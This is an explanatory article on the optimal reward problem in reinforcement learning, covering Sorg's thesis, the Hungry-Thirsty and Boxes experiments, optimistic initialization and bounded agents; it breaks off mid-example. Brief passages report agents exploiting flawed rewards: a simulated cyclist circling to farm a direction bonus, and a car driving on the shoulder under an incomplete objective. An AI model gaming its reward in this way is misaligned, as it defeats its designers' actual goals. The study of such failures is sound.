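# The Optimal Reward Problem: Choosing Rewards for Bounded Agents

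## What is the optimal reward problem?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, agents learn or plan to maximise a numerical signal called reward. The designer of such an agent already has an objective, such as winning chess games or delivering parcels. The optimal reward problem is to choose the reward function that makes the agent's behaviour score best on that objective.

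The obvious reward to give an agent is the designer's objective, and in standard practice a single function both scores the agent and steers its learning. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011), a doctoral thesis at the University of Michigan, separates these two roles. The designer uses the objective to score the agent's whole history, while the agent learns or plans to maximise its reward. A reward that simply restates the objective is called the objective reward, but the designer is free to choose a different one.

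Chess shows why a designer might want that freedom. A program rewarded only for winning gets one piece of feedback per game, so planning takes a lot of computation and learning is hard. Rewarding it for capturing the opponent's queen too makes feedback more frequent, even though the designer cares only about winning. Whether the program then wins more games depends on the program as well as on chess. The same question arises in natural selection, which has no designer. The objective is reproductive success, and the reward is whatever animals find satisfying.

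### Reinforcement learning in brief

Suppose a robot carries parcels down a corridor to a mail room. At each time step it is in some *state*, such as "in the corridor, holding a parcel". It picks an *action*, such as rolling forward, and then enters a new state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, for example going to the charger if the battery is low and otherwise heading for the mail room. The *reward* is a number the robot receives at every step, say 1 when it delivers a parcel and 0 otherwise.

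The robot's task is to maximise its total future reward. Most algorithms *discount* that total by multiplying each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step until it arrives. With γ = 0.9, a delivery now counts as 1, one on the next step as 0.9, and one ten steps from now as about 0.35. The discounted total is called the *return*.

The robot gets no reward in the corridor, but it still has to choose, so it needs an estimate of how much reward each choice leads to. A *value function* provides this estimate by giving each state a value, which is the return the agent expects from that state onwards. For a robot carrying a parcel, the doorway of the mail room has a high value even though standing there brings no reward.

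Many experiments on optimal rewards use Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When an action takes the agent from s to s′ and brings reward r, the algorithm revises its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

The bracket contains a new estimate, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action b in the new state. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one. Suppose every estimate starts at 0, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The first time the robot rolls from the doorway into the mail room and delivers, the estimate for "forward, at the doorway" rises to 0.1. On the next trip, the step from corridor to doorway gives no reward, but the best estimate at the doorway is now 0.1, so the estimate for "forward,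 in the corridor" rises to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. Over many trips, value spreads backwards along the route. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it acts at random so that it keeps trying alternatives.

Q-learning converges to the best policy for whatever reward it receives, given unlimited experience and a state that captures everything relevant. Real agents have finite lifetimes, and many cannot observe everything relevant.

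### Where reward comes from

The usual diagram of reinforcement learning places a "critic" in the environment that evaluates the agent and sends it reward signals. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, warns against reading this diagram as a picture of an animal in its surroundings, because the "agent" is only the component of an animal or robot that learns from reward. The rest of the body, including the muscles and the brain circuits that compute reward, is part of that component's environment. On this view, every reward signal arises inside the organism. A pat on the head may trigger one, and a drink of water triggers one when the animal is thirsty, but recalling a memory may also trigger one without any outside event.

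Sorg applies the same point to machines. An outside critic that sends the right number at the right moment rarely exists, so designers build one. Even when a person sends a signal, someone has to decide that the machine will treat it as reward. The reward function is therefore part of the agent's design, like its memory or learning rate.

*Primary reward* is the reward given by the agent's built-in critic. Evolution or a designer fixes it before the agent's life begins, and learning does not remove it. *Learned value*, which psychologists call secondary reward, is the agent's estimate of the primary reward to come. The parcel robot gets primary reward for deliveries, while the doorway has only learned value. If the mail room closed for good and the robot kept visiting, Q-learning would gradually bring the doorway's value back to zero, but the critic would still give a reward of 1 for any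 delivery made elsewhere. Learned value can predict reward that is far off. Barto's example is TD-Gammon, a backgammon program whose value function in effect rewards an early move that sets up a win much later. The optimal reward problem concerns the choice of primary reward. Learned value then results from that choice and the agent's experience.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation

The researchers who first posed the problem wanted to settle an argument about motivation. Psychologists call motivation extrinsic when someone acts for a separate outcome, such as a prize or a high grade, and intrinsic when someone does a thing because it is interesting or enjoyable. Harry Harlow used the term "intrinsic" in 1950 to describe the motivation of rhesus monkeys that worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without outside reward. Other experimenters found that hungry rats will under some conditions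 explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, and that rats will cross an electrified grid to reach somewhere new.

These findings conflicted with the influential theory of Clark Hull, who traced all motivation to bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, either directly or through learned association. On Hull's account, curiosity would have to be learned, with an animal exploring because exploring had once led to food. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, give two pieces of evidence against this. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to connect exploring with the relief of a need. And a learned, or secondary, reward stops motivating animals unless the primary reward keeps following it, whereas the chance to explore continues to motivate them without that reinforcement. Singh and colleagues therefore class the rewards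 of curiosity and play as primary rewards that evolved.

Extrinsic and intrinsic rewards can both depend on the organism's inner state and on the outside world. The appeal of food, an extrinsic reward, depends on hunger, while curiosity, which is intrinsic, usually needs an object in the world. So the two kinds of reward can't be distinguished by whether they come from outside or inside the organism, either.

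Singh and colleagues conclude that the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic reward is "one of degree". Rewarding activities vary in how directly they bear on evolutionary success. Sex bears on it fairly directly, while childhood play contributes through a longer and less certain causal chain. Both only predict evolutionary success, so in a strict sense every primary reward would count as intrinsic. Barto likens the distinction to the one between basic and applied research. Applied research aims at an identifiable benefit, while the benefits of basic research come about in ways nobody can trace in advance, yet it can be hard to find any feature of a particular project that marks it as one or the other.

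Barto also compares evolution to learning within a lifetime. Just as an animal learns to value whatever predicts primary reward, evolution attaches primary reward, over many generations, to whatever predicts reproductive success. But learned value fades when the prediction stops coming true, while an evolved reward stays in place for the rest of the animal's life.

This is a claim about where rewards come from. Barto himself notes that psychologists and neuroscientists now see reward signals as only one component of motivation. Placing play and eating on a scale by their distance from reproductive success also doesn't show whether the brain handles them in the same way.

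### The definition

In notation close to Sorg's, the optimal reward is

R* = argmax_{R ∈ 𝓡} E[ F(h) ], where M ∼ P and h ∼ M⟨G(R)⟩

M is an environment drawn from P, the distribution of environments the agent may meet. G is the agent without its reward function, with its learning algorithm, memory, planning depth (how many steps ahead it looks) and all other settings specified. Adding a reward function R gives G(R), a complete agent that can act. M⟨G(R)⟩ denotes that agent acting in M, and h is one resulting history, the whole sequence of observations and actions over a lifetime. F is the designer's objective, which assigns each history a number, such as the count of parcels delivered. E takes the average over everything that chance decides, including the environment, its responses and the agent's random actions. 𝓡 is the set of reward functions under consideration, and argmax selects the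 one with the highest average value of F.

The reward function R affects the score F(h) only by changing what the agent does. The agent's total reward isn't part of the score, so a robot that collected a lot of reward but delivered nothing would score zero.

F can take almost any form. Sorg usually builds it from an objective reward at each step and a rule for accumulating those rewards, such as a sum or a long-run average. The agent can accumulate its own reward differently. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, for example, the agents discount future reward with γ = 0.99, while F counts every meal equally, regardless of when it is eaten.

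Suppose half of all buildings are easy, with the mail room in plain view, and half are hard, with the mail room hidden behind several turns. Reward A is given only for deliveries. Reward B adds a small bonus for entering rooms the robot has not visited lately. With A, the robot delivers 40 parcels in an easy building and 2 in a hard one. With B, it delivers 36 and 20. B is the optimal reward of the two because it averages 28 deliveries to A's 21, even though it does worse than A in the easy buildings.

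Finding R* involves two searches, one inside the other. During its lifetime, the agent searches for good behaviour under the reward it has. An outer search compares reward functions by the designer's objective. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, compare them by simulation. For each candidate reward, they draw an environment, reset the agent's estimates, run it for its lifetime and score the history, then average the scores over many repetitions. They also try each candidate with a coarse grid of learning rates and exploration rates and keep its best result, so that an unsuitable learning rate does not make a good reward look bad.

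Singh, Lewis and Barto expected primary reward to capture what stays the same across environments, and learned value to capture what is peculiar to one of them. Looking into unvisited rooms helps the robot in any unfamiliar building, but the robot has to learn the route to the mail room in each one. Barto makes the same prediction about animals. Evolution might make the fixed features of places where food tends to occur attractive in themselves, but it would not make a particular spot attractive unless animals had fed there for many generations.

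Sorg writes the definition for a single environment and loses nothing by it, because a distribution of environments can become one environment with a coin toss at the start. In the parcel case, the combined environment begins by tossing a fair coin, out of the agent's sight. On heads it behaves as an easy building from then on, and on tails as a hard one. The average score in the combined environment is

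E[F(h)] = ½ E[F(h) | easy] + ½ E[F(h) | hard]

which for reward B is ½ × 36 + ½ × 20 = 28, exactly as before. With more than two environments, a weighted die replaces the coin. The agent's ignorance of which building it is in has become ignorance of a hidden fact about one world. Sorg's definition allows for that, since it lets the agent's choices depend on its whole history and does not assume that the latest observation reveals everything.

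### The guarantee and its limits

Write J(R) for the average score E[F(h)] of the agent G(R). By definition, J(R*) ≥ J(R) for every R in the set 𝓡. If the objective reward R_O belongs to 𝓡, then R_O is one of those functions, and so

J(R*) ≥ J(R_O).

The proof makes no assumptions about how the agent learns or about the environment, and it holds even if the designer and agent accumulate reward differently. All of Sorg's experiments include the objective reward in the search set so that the condition is met.

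The result is also weak. The same reasoning shows that the best learning rate in a set does at least as well as any other in the set, and it gives no reason to expect R* to differ from R_O. The subject is interesting because the inequality was strict in some experiments, such as the Boxes and Hungry-Thirsty simulations, where the best rewards also favoured opening boxes and quenching thirst.

An optimal reward is optimal only within 𝓡, which people choose by hand. The set of all functions from histories to numbers is far too large to search, so experimenters pick a few features and let the reward depend on those. In the Boxes experiment of Singh and colleagues, the reward could depend on whether the agent was hungry and whether each box was open, but not on where the agent stood, so the search could not have found a reward for visiting a particular corner. When the best reward in such a search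 is for some intermediate condition, this shows only that the condition did best among those the experimenters included.

The searches are also approximate. They try a grid of values and estimate each average from a finite number of simulated lives, and the proof does not cover the reward function they find. If the objective reward was among the candidates, the winner did at least as well as it did in the simulated lives. But picking the highest of thousands of noisy averages favours lucky candidates, so a small margin would need checking on new simulated lives. Singh and colleagues do not claim to have found true optima, and say their argument requires only rewards that do better than others.

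The choice of R_O can also distort the comparison, because many reward functions express the same objective. In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward shifts every value by c/(1 − γ), which is 100c when γ = 0.99, but does not change the ranking of policies. The shift can still change how a Q-learner behaves. If its estimates start at zero and ordinary steps give a small negative reward, the actions it has tried look worse than those it has not, so it explores more. Comparing R* with a poorly scaled objective reward would therefore exaggerate the benefit of changing the goal. Singh and colleagues and Sorg both guard against this by also searching for the best version of the objective reward.

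Finally, the definition assumes F is known. Sorg sets aside the separate problem that designers often do not fully understand their own preferences, and illustrates it with a self-driving car that is rewarded for arriving and penalised for crashing. The car may drive on the shoulder because nobody thought to penalise that. If F has the same omission, the outer search will not correct it and may well select a reward that leads the agent to exploit it.

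### The "what, not how" rule

In the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give designers advice that seems to forbid all this. They write, in a passage that Singh and colleagues quote, that reward is for conveying to a robot "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved". They also use chess as an example, but they disagree with Sorg. They advise rewarding the program only for winning, because a program that earns reward for taking pieces may find ways to take them and still lose the game.

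Sorg recounts an experiment by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who trained a simulated cyclist to reach a goal and added a small bonus for travelling in the right direction. Without a matching penalty for travelling in the wrong direction, the cyclist rode in circles and collected the bonus repeatedly. Later researchers found a class of extra rewards, called potential-based shaping, that avoids this problem by leaving the optimal policy unchanged.

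Barto co-wrote both the textbook and the papers on optimal reward, and he and his coauthors do not withdraw the rule in those papers. Singh and colleagues call it good cautionary advice for a designer who adds knowledge to the reward by guesswork. But they claim that rewards encoding knowledge of *how* to reach the goal exist, can produce large gains, and can be found by extensive search. A designer who rewards direction of travel is guessing that this will help, whereas an outer search simulates the cyclist, counts the arrivals and drops a reward that leads to circling. This addresses the problem raised in the textbook only to the extent that the simulated lives resemble the ones the agent will actually lead. In an environment outside P, the agent can still earn reward for an intermediate step without achieving the objective, which is the failure described in the textbook.

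### Origins of the problem

The idea of searching for rewards by their effect on fitness goes back at least to *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992, often cited as 1991), which let simulated evolution shape what learning agents found rewarding. According to Singh and colleagues, the rewards that evolved were secondary rewards, and the work had no general theory. Around the same time, other researchers were giving agents goals beyond the task by hand. In 1990, Sutton added a bonus for actions the agent had not taken recently, and in 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber rewarded agents for improving their model of the world. Sorg argues that this tradition never clearly separated the agent's goals from the designer's, which left no common standard for comparing invented rewards.

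The standard comes from a 2009 paper by Singh, Lewis and Barto, presented at a cognitive science conference. It framed the problem in evolutionary terms, with a fitness function in the place of F. Barto traces part of the inspiration to the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who asked in 2006 why people have utility for anything besides successful descendants, if evolution selects only for those. A longer paper, with Sorg as a fourth author, extended the experiments to agents that plan with a learned model and cannot see where their food is. Sorg's thesis then replaced evolution with a human designer. Searching for a reward complicates the design process, so Sorg also had to ask when a designer gains enough from the search to justify the trouble. The answer depends on the agent's limits.

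## What did the best rewards found by search pay for?

Singh and colleagues ran their first searches in two simulated worlds, Hungry-Thirsty and Boxes, which are small enough for a computer to try thousands of reward functions. To eat, the agent has to drink first in Hungry-Thirsty and open boxes in Boxes. The researchers scored the agents only on eating, but the rewards that led to the most eating also favoured drinking and opening boxes.

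In both worlds, the agent lives on the same 6 × 6 grid, which walls divide into four rooms connected by gaps. It can step north, south, east or west, but a step sometimes fails and leaves it where it was. It learns by Q-learning with γ = 0.99, and its estimates start at random values between −0.001 and 0.001. The score covers the agent's whole lifetime, so an agent that learns slowly misses meals it can't make up later.

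### Hungry-Thirsty

At the start of each lifetime, the simulation puts food in one randomly chosen corner and water in another, and both stay there. Besides moving, the agent can eat and drink. Eating works only at the food, and only when the agent is not thirsty. A meal leaves the agent not hungry for one step, which adds one point to its score. Drinking earns no points but quenches the agent's thirst, which returns with probability 0.1 on every later step, so a drink lasts ten steps on average.

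An agent that reaches the food while it is not thirsty can eat on every step until it gets thirsty again. Then it has to walk to the water and back. *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization* (Dabney and Barto, 2010) gives the distance between two corners of this grid as 5, 7, 10 or 15 steps, depending on the walls. If no move fails, the probability that the agent gets back to the food before it is thirsty again is about 0.9^d, where d is the distance. That is 59% for the nearest corners and 21% for the farthest, so the agent often arrives thirsty and cannot eat.

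The agent observes its position, whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty. Singh and colleagues let the reward depend only on hunger and thirst, which gives four combinations. They tried 3,240 ways of assigning the four combinations values between −1 and 1, with a lifetime of 75,000 steps. The best reward function was this one:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
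| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The bottom row rewards eating. The top row covers nearly all of the agent's remaining time, and its penalty is smaller when the agent isn't thirsty. Surprisingly, the bottom row reverses this pattern, giving twice as much reward for a meal when thirst has just returned. Singh and colleagues disregard that difference because the agent is so rarely in either state. Thirst returns on only about one meal in ten, so the search probably gave little basis for choosing 1.0 over another positive number.

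For comparison, the experimenters picked two kinds of objective reward from the same set. A *simple* objective reward gives some positive number when the agent is not hungry and zero otherwise. A *two-valued* objective reward can use any two numbers, including a negative one for when the agent is hungry. Neither depends on thirst. The best simple reward did very poorly. The best two-valued reward did much better, but many other reward functions significantly outperformed it throughout the agent's lifetime (p < 10⁻⁵).

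To find what the best reward functions had in common, Singh and colleagues computed a thirst penalty for each one, defined as the reward for being hungry and not thirsty minus the reward for being hungry and thirsty. For the best reward function, it is −0.01 − (−0.05) = 0.04. They then plotted the highest score achieved at each penalty. Every reward function that beat the best two-valued reward had a positive thirst penalty. The scores peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only penalties in a narrow range around that value did better than no penalty.

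### Why the best thirst penalty is small

Without a penalty for thirst, the agent gets no immediate signal that drinking is useful. Value has to spread back from the food, along the route to the water, to the act of drinking, and then along the routes by which a thirsty agent reaches the water. A penalty of 0.04 per thirsty step gives an earlier signal, because a drink prevents the penalty for about ten steps, or about 0.4 in total, even if the agent has never eaten.

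A large penalty gives the same signal but also makes it costly to leave the water. Suppose a thirsty step costs P more than a step with thirst quenched, and a meal is worth m more than a step spent drinking. The agent sets out for food d steps away and turns back when thirst returns. With probability 0.9^d it arrives in time and eats about ten meals, so the expected gain is 10m × 0.9^d. It then walks back thirsty, either from the food or from wherever thirst overtook it, which takes 10(1 − 0.9^d) steps on average. If one ignores discounting and failed moves, the trip pays only when

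P < m × 0.9^d / (1 − 0.9^d).

If a meal is worth about 0.5, the limit is 0.7 when the food is 5 steps away and 0.13 when it is 15 steps away. Above the limit, an agent that has learned perfectly will stay at the water and drink for the rest of its life. Singh and colleagues saw this pattern in the simulations. Under some reward functions, the agent's thirst was quenched far more of the time than under the best one, but the agent ate too little.

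People who write rewards by hand make the same mistake. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to choose a reward for a version of Hungry-Thirsty. Just over half submitted one whose optimal policy failed the task in at least one arrangement of food and water. One participant gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two, and 1.0 for being neither. On this participant's smaller 4 × 4 grid, the reward worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but when they were in opposite corners the optimal policy was to stay at the water. The formula gives the same results, since the thirst penalty of 0.55 is below the limit of about 1.3 for corners three steps apart but above the limit of 0.3 for corners nine steps apart.

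Most participants had ranked the four states by how good each seemed and assigned rewards in that order, so being neither hungry nor thirsty got the highest reward. But a smaller reward that the agent can collect on every step may add up to more than a larger one it has to travel for.

### Boxes

In the second world, two identical boxes stand in randomly chosen corners. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, then fully open, and the food escapes. The agent therefore has to open a box and eat on the next step. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step, with new food inside. Each meal scores one point and leaves the agent satiated for one step. The agent can tell from anywhere whether each box is open, half-open or closed.

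Singh and colleagues let the reward depend on hunger and the state of the two boxes, and tried 54,000 reward functions under two conditions. In the *constant* condition, closed boxes contain food throughout a lifetime of 10,000 steps. In the *step* condition, the lifetime is 20,000 steps and the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000, so no agent can score until halfway through its life. The experimenters meant this as an extreme version of childhood, when an animal can play but its actions don't yet affect its fitness.

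The table gives the best reward function and the best two-valued objective reward for each condition.

| State of agent and boxes | Constant: best | Constant: two-valued | Step: best | Step: two-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
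| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In the constant condition, the best reward gives the agent 0.1 or 0.2 for opening a box, before it has eaten anything. It also favours using both boxes. Opening a box and eating from it brings 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 if the other box is open, but only 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 if it is closed. The lowest reward, −0.05, applies when one box is open and the other closed, as is usually the case when an agent waits beside a box it has just emptied. Agents with the two-valued reward mostly waited this way, while agents with the best reward ran back and forth between the boxes.

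In the step condition, no state gives positive reward until food appears. A hungry agent loses 0.05 on every step except the one after it opens a box, when it loses only 0.01. For the first 10,000 steps, this small difference is the only part of its reward the agent can influence. So it learns the way to the boxes and keeps opening them, which Singh and colleagues call play. Once food appears, the agent still has to discover that eating works, but it discovers this at a box it already visits and opens. Its score then rises at a nearly constant rate from step 10,000 onwards.

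The two-valued reward does not prepare the agent in this way. Before food appears, the reward is −0.01 at every step whatever the agent does, so every policy has the same return, −0.01/(1 − 0.99) = −1, and the agent has no reason to prefer the boxes to a bare wall. It can learn that opening boxes leads to food only after step 10,000, so its score climbs slowly at first from that point.

Researchers disagree about whether running between boxes is the better strategy. Singh and colleagues say they chose the closing probability to make running better, since a box takes ten steps on average to close and the average walk between boxes is shorter. Dabney and Barto reply that the box beside the agent will usually close before the agent could have reached the other one, and conclude that the agent should stay. Neither argument is based on the number of steps each meal takes. An agent that stays waits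 about ten steps for the box to close and needs two more to open it and eat, so it eats about once every twelve steps. An agent that runs needs two steps plus the distance between the boxes, plus a wait if the other box is still open when it arrives. If moves never fail, that comes to about ten steps per meal when the boxes are 5 steps apart, eleven when they are 7 apart, thirteen at 10 and seventeen at 15. Running is therefore better in half of the arrangements and worse in the other half. The reward for keeping both boxes open may have succeeded partly because it got agents to open boxes early in life, and less because running was the better strategy.

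### What the reward contains and what the agent learns

Singh and colleagues hypothesized that primary reward would capture what the environments have in common, while learned value would capture what is specific to each. They expected the best reward to depend on the agent's structure as well.

In every Hungry-Thirsty environment, thirst prevents eating, and the best reward has a thirst penalty. The water's location varies between environments, and each agent learns it. Singh and colleagues show the policy that one agent had learned by the end of its life. When thirsty, it walks down a corridor to the water, and when not thirsty, it walks back up to the food. Away from that corridor its choices are mostly random, because it has hardly been there. The same reward function would have produced a different route if the food and water had been arranged differently. In Boxes, the best reward likewise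 favours opening boxes, and the agent learns where they are.

The experiments illustrate this division of labour more than they test it, because the rewards in both searches could not depend on the agent's position, so the location of the water had to end up in the learned values. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, removed that restriction. He used genetic programming, which breeds and selects small computer programs, to write reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty. When the programs could use only hunger and thirst, the evolved reward beat the best of the 3,240, since evolution could choose numbers outside the preset list. When the programs could also use the agent's coordinates, the result was only slightly better. That fits the hypothesis, because the corners holding food and water change from one lifetime to the next, so a reward for any particular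 corner would often mislead the agent.

A result from Dabney and Barto fits it less well. They improved a reward function for Boxes step by step, and the final version worked very well in some arrangements and badly in others. It still had the highest total score of those they compared, because quick success in some environments made up for failure in the rest. A reward is optimal if it gives the best average, which it can do either by encoding what all the environments share or by specialising in those that add more to the average.

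### Optimistic starting estimates

Small negative rewards make a Q-learner explore more. This extra exploration, which has nothing to do with water or boxes, accounts for some of the gain over the simple objective reward.

Suppose the agent is standing next to a wall, and its highest starting estimate, 0.001, happens to be for walking into that wall. The move leaves it where it was. With a simple objective reward it receives 0, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the new estimate is

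0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.000999.

The estimate has fallen by one part in a thousand, so the agent walks into the wall again. If the next-best action starts at 0.0005, the agent will make about 700 attempts before it switches, unless a random action moves it first. If each hungry step instead gives −0.05, the first attempt lowers the estimate to about −0.004, below every starting estimate, and the agent immediately tries something else. Starting estimates near zero are now optimistic, meaning that they are higher than what the agent will get from ordinary steps.

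Leaving the rewards alone and raising the starting estimates would produce the same exploration. *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning* (2014) uses this equivalence by lowering every reward by 1 − γ, which makes a starting estimate of zero optimistic. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) works out the opposite case, in which raising every reward acts like lowering the starting estimates and makes the agent stick to what it knows.

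For Q-learning the equivalence is exact. Add a constant c to every reward and k = c/(1 − γ) to every starting estimate. Each update then changes by

(1 − α)k + α(c + γk) = k,

because c + γk = k. All the estimates remain exactly k higher than they would have been, their order is the same, and the agent makes the same choices. The two-valued reward from the step condition, 0.5 when satiated and −0.01 when hungry, is therefore the same thing as a simple reward of 0.51 and 0 for an agent whose estimates start one unit higher.

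A two-valued reward is still the objective reward, since it distinguishes only between eating and not eating, but it can make the agent as optimistic as the range of numbers allows. In both conditions of Boxes, the best two-valued reward found by search gave hunger a small negative number. The gap between the simple reward and the best two-valued reward therefore measures what optimism contributes. Any lead the best reward has over the two-valued one must come from treating some hungry states differently from others, and Singh and colleagues found such a lead in both worlds.

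Even that lead may partly reflect better exploration. In Hungry-Thirsty, the best reward penalizes a hungry agent five times as much per step when it is also thirsty. The agent's value estimates for thirsty states therefore fall faster, so it tries new actions sooner when it needs to find water. A uniform penalty cannot direct exploration this way. The experiments do not separate this effect from the more obvious one, that the agent returns to the water because drinking reduces the penalty.

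The lead also depends on the learning algorithm. Dabney and Barto repeated the comparison with agents that used SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates according to the actions the agent tends to take. In Boxes, the best reward from Singh and colleagues' search scored a total of 13,374, 13% more than the 11,847 for a simple reward that Dabney and Barto wrote by hand from the fitness function. In Hungry-Thirsty, a hand-written reward of 1.0 for becoming not hungry and −0.1 for everything else was competitive with the best reward from the exhaustive search.

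### Did means become ends?

In one sense, a means such as drinking became an end in these experiments. The thirst penalty is primary reward, so it does not depend on the agent having learned that drinking leads to food, and experience will not remove it. In a world with water but no food, an agent with the best Hungry-Thirsty reward would still learn to drink. Agents did something similar in the first half of the step condition, when they opened empty boxes for 10,000 steps.

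Every winning reward function still gives its largest rewards for eating, and the extra reward for relieving thirst is 0.04 a step. The largest reward doesn't by itself determine what an agent does, because smaller rewards can add up over time. The participant in Booth and colleagues' study whose agent stayed at the water had also given the highest reward to a state that requires eating. With the winning rewards, agents left the water to eat, and rewards that made the intermediate step too attractive scored worse. This also happened in Boxes, where some reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time than the best one did, but those agents did not stop to eat.

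The experimenters also decided which means could be rewarded as ends. They included the state of the boxes so that the reward could encourage playing with them, and they chose the candidate numbers after trying out various rewards. The Hungry-Thirsty search could still have selected a reward that didn't encourage avoiding thirst, because its 3,240 candidates included reward functions with no thirst penalty and others that favoured thirst. None of those beat the best two-valued reward.

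In a later search, the best rewards did not penalize thirst. Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 reward functions on a version of Hungry-Thirsty with 200-step episodes. For Q-learning with γ = 0.99, the best gave −0.05 in both hungry states and 0.5 in both non-hungry states, which is a two-valued objective reward. For PPO and A2C, which train neural networks, the best of 107 candidates was the plain task score, 1 when not hungry and 0 otherwise. The values they searched did not allow a penalty of exactly 0.04, and the peak that Singh and colleagues found was narrow, so a finer search might have restored some reward for drinking. But Booth and colleagues also gave their Q-learning agents 2,000 episodes, or 400,000 steps, which is more than five times the original lifetime. The agents therefore had more time to discover for themselves that drinking leads to food.

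## Why would a limited agent do better with a different goal?

A short life is one limit on an agent, and a Q-learner with enough time in Hungry-Thirsty can discover that water is useful without any reward for drinking. But an agent may have limits that more time does not remove, such as looking only a few steps ahead, forgetting where it has already searched, or having a model of the world that experience cannot correct. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argued that limits like these are the reason to change an agent's goal. A designer who could build an agent without limits would gain nothing by changing its goal.

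Sorg notes that an agent that has trouble maximising the objective will generally have trouble maximising other things too, so it isn't obvious that a different goal should help. To help, the new goal has to be one that this particular agent can pursue within its limits, and pursuing it has to serve the original objective.

### Limited and unlimited agents

The average score J(R) takes everything about the agent except its reward as fixed. To let the designer vary the rest of the design too, call it θ and write J(R, θ). Real designers can choose θ only from a limited set Θ, for example the planners that run fast enough on their computer. Let Θ̄ be the set of all possible agents, meaning every rule that turns a history into a choice of action. In the version of the comparison that Sorg later settled on, there are four best scores:

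| | Limited designs Θ | All designs Θ̄ |
|---|---|---|
| Objective reward R_O | A = max J(R_O, θ) | B = max J(R_O, θ) |
| Any reward in 𝓡 | C = max J(R, θ) | D = max J(R, θ) |

If 𝓡 contains R_O, moving one cell right or down adds candidates to the search and removes none. The maximum therefore cannot fall, so A ≤ B ≤ D and A ≤ C ≤ D.

B and D are also equal. Whatever reward the agent in cell D has, its behaviour is some rule that turns histories into actions. Θ̄ contains every such rule, so the designer could have chosen the same behaviour while leaving the objective reward in place, and D cannot exceed B. The full ordering is

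A ≤ C ≤ B = D.

Changing an agent's reward can at most close the gap between how well it does when rewarded for the designer's goal and the best possible performance on that goal. An agent with no limits already achieves the best possible performance, so a different reward can't improve it.

An agent has "no limits" here only if it can follow the best rule in Θ̄, which remembers everything relevant and weighs each observation by how likely it is in each environment the agent might be in. A planner with unlimited computing time but a mistaken model is still limited. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels set a similar condition in their account of human preferences: only an agent that fully understood the world could do without a taste for food and sex.

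The ordering does not show that C is ever greater than A. That depends on the agent and environment, and Sorg and colleagues support the claim with experiments. They keep θ fixed and compare the agent's score under the objective reward with its score under the best reward they can find. A better θ might also have closed the gap between those scores.

The comparison builds on *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995), which defines the best agent for a given machine as the highest-scoring program the machine can run. This definition does not mention reward, and since it covers every program the machine can run, no reward-driven agent for that machine can beat it. Sorg replies that a search over rewards need not exclude any of these programs. A designer who wants the agent to follow a rule exactly can give a reward of 0 for the action the rule prescribes and −1 for any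 other. Even an agent that looks only one step ahead will then obey the rule, whatever it believes about the world. A reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere specifies only the goal, so the agent must plan how to reach it. Most rewards lie between these two extremes, and a weaker planner needs a reward that specifies more of its behavior.

In *Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams*, Liu, Singh and colleagues extend the problem to teams that share one objective. They look for a separate reward for each member that makes the team do better than when every member follows the team's reward.

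### A corridor with a doorway

A corridor has seven squares, numbered 0 to 6. The agent starts at 0, there is a doorway at 3, and reaching the goal at 6 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. On each step the agent can move left, move right or stay, and moving left from 0 leaves it where it is. Before each step it compares all possible three-step plans, with γ = 0.99, and makes the first move of the best one. If several first moves tie, it picks among them at random. The designer wants the agent to reach the goal in as few steps as possible.

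From squares 0, 1 and 2, no three-step plan reaches the goal, so every plan is worth 0 and the agent moves at random. At square 0 only one move in three makes progress, so it takes 3 steps on average to get to square 1. Getting from 1 to 2 takes 6 steps on average, because the agent sometimes slips back and has to repeat the earlier stage, and getting from 2 to 3 takes 9. From square 3, the doorway, a three-step plan does reach the goal, and the agent walks there in 3 steps. The average total is 3 + 6 + 9 + 3 = 21 steps.

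Now add a reward r for every step that ends at the doorway. At square 0, the plan "right, right, right" is worth γ²r and all other plans are worth 0, so the agent walks straight to the doorway. Once there, it can leave for the goal or stay where it is:

- leaving is worth γ² = 0.9801
- staying is worth r(1 + γ + γ²) = 2.9701r

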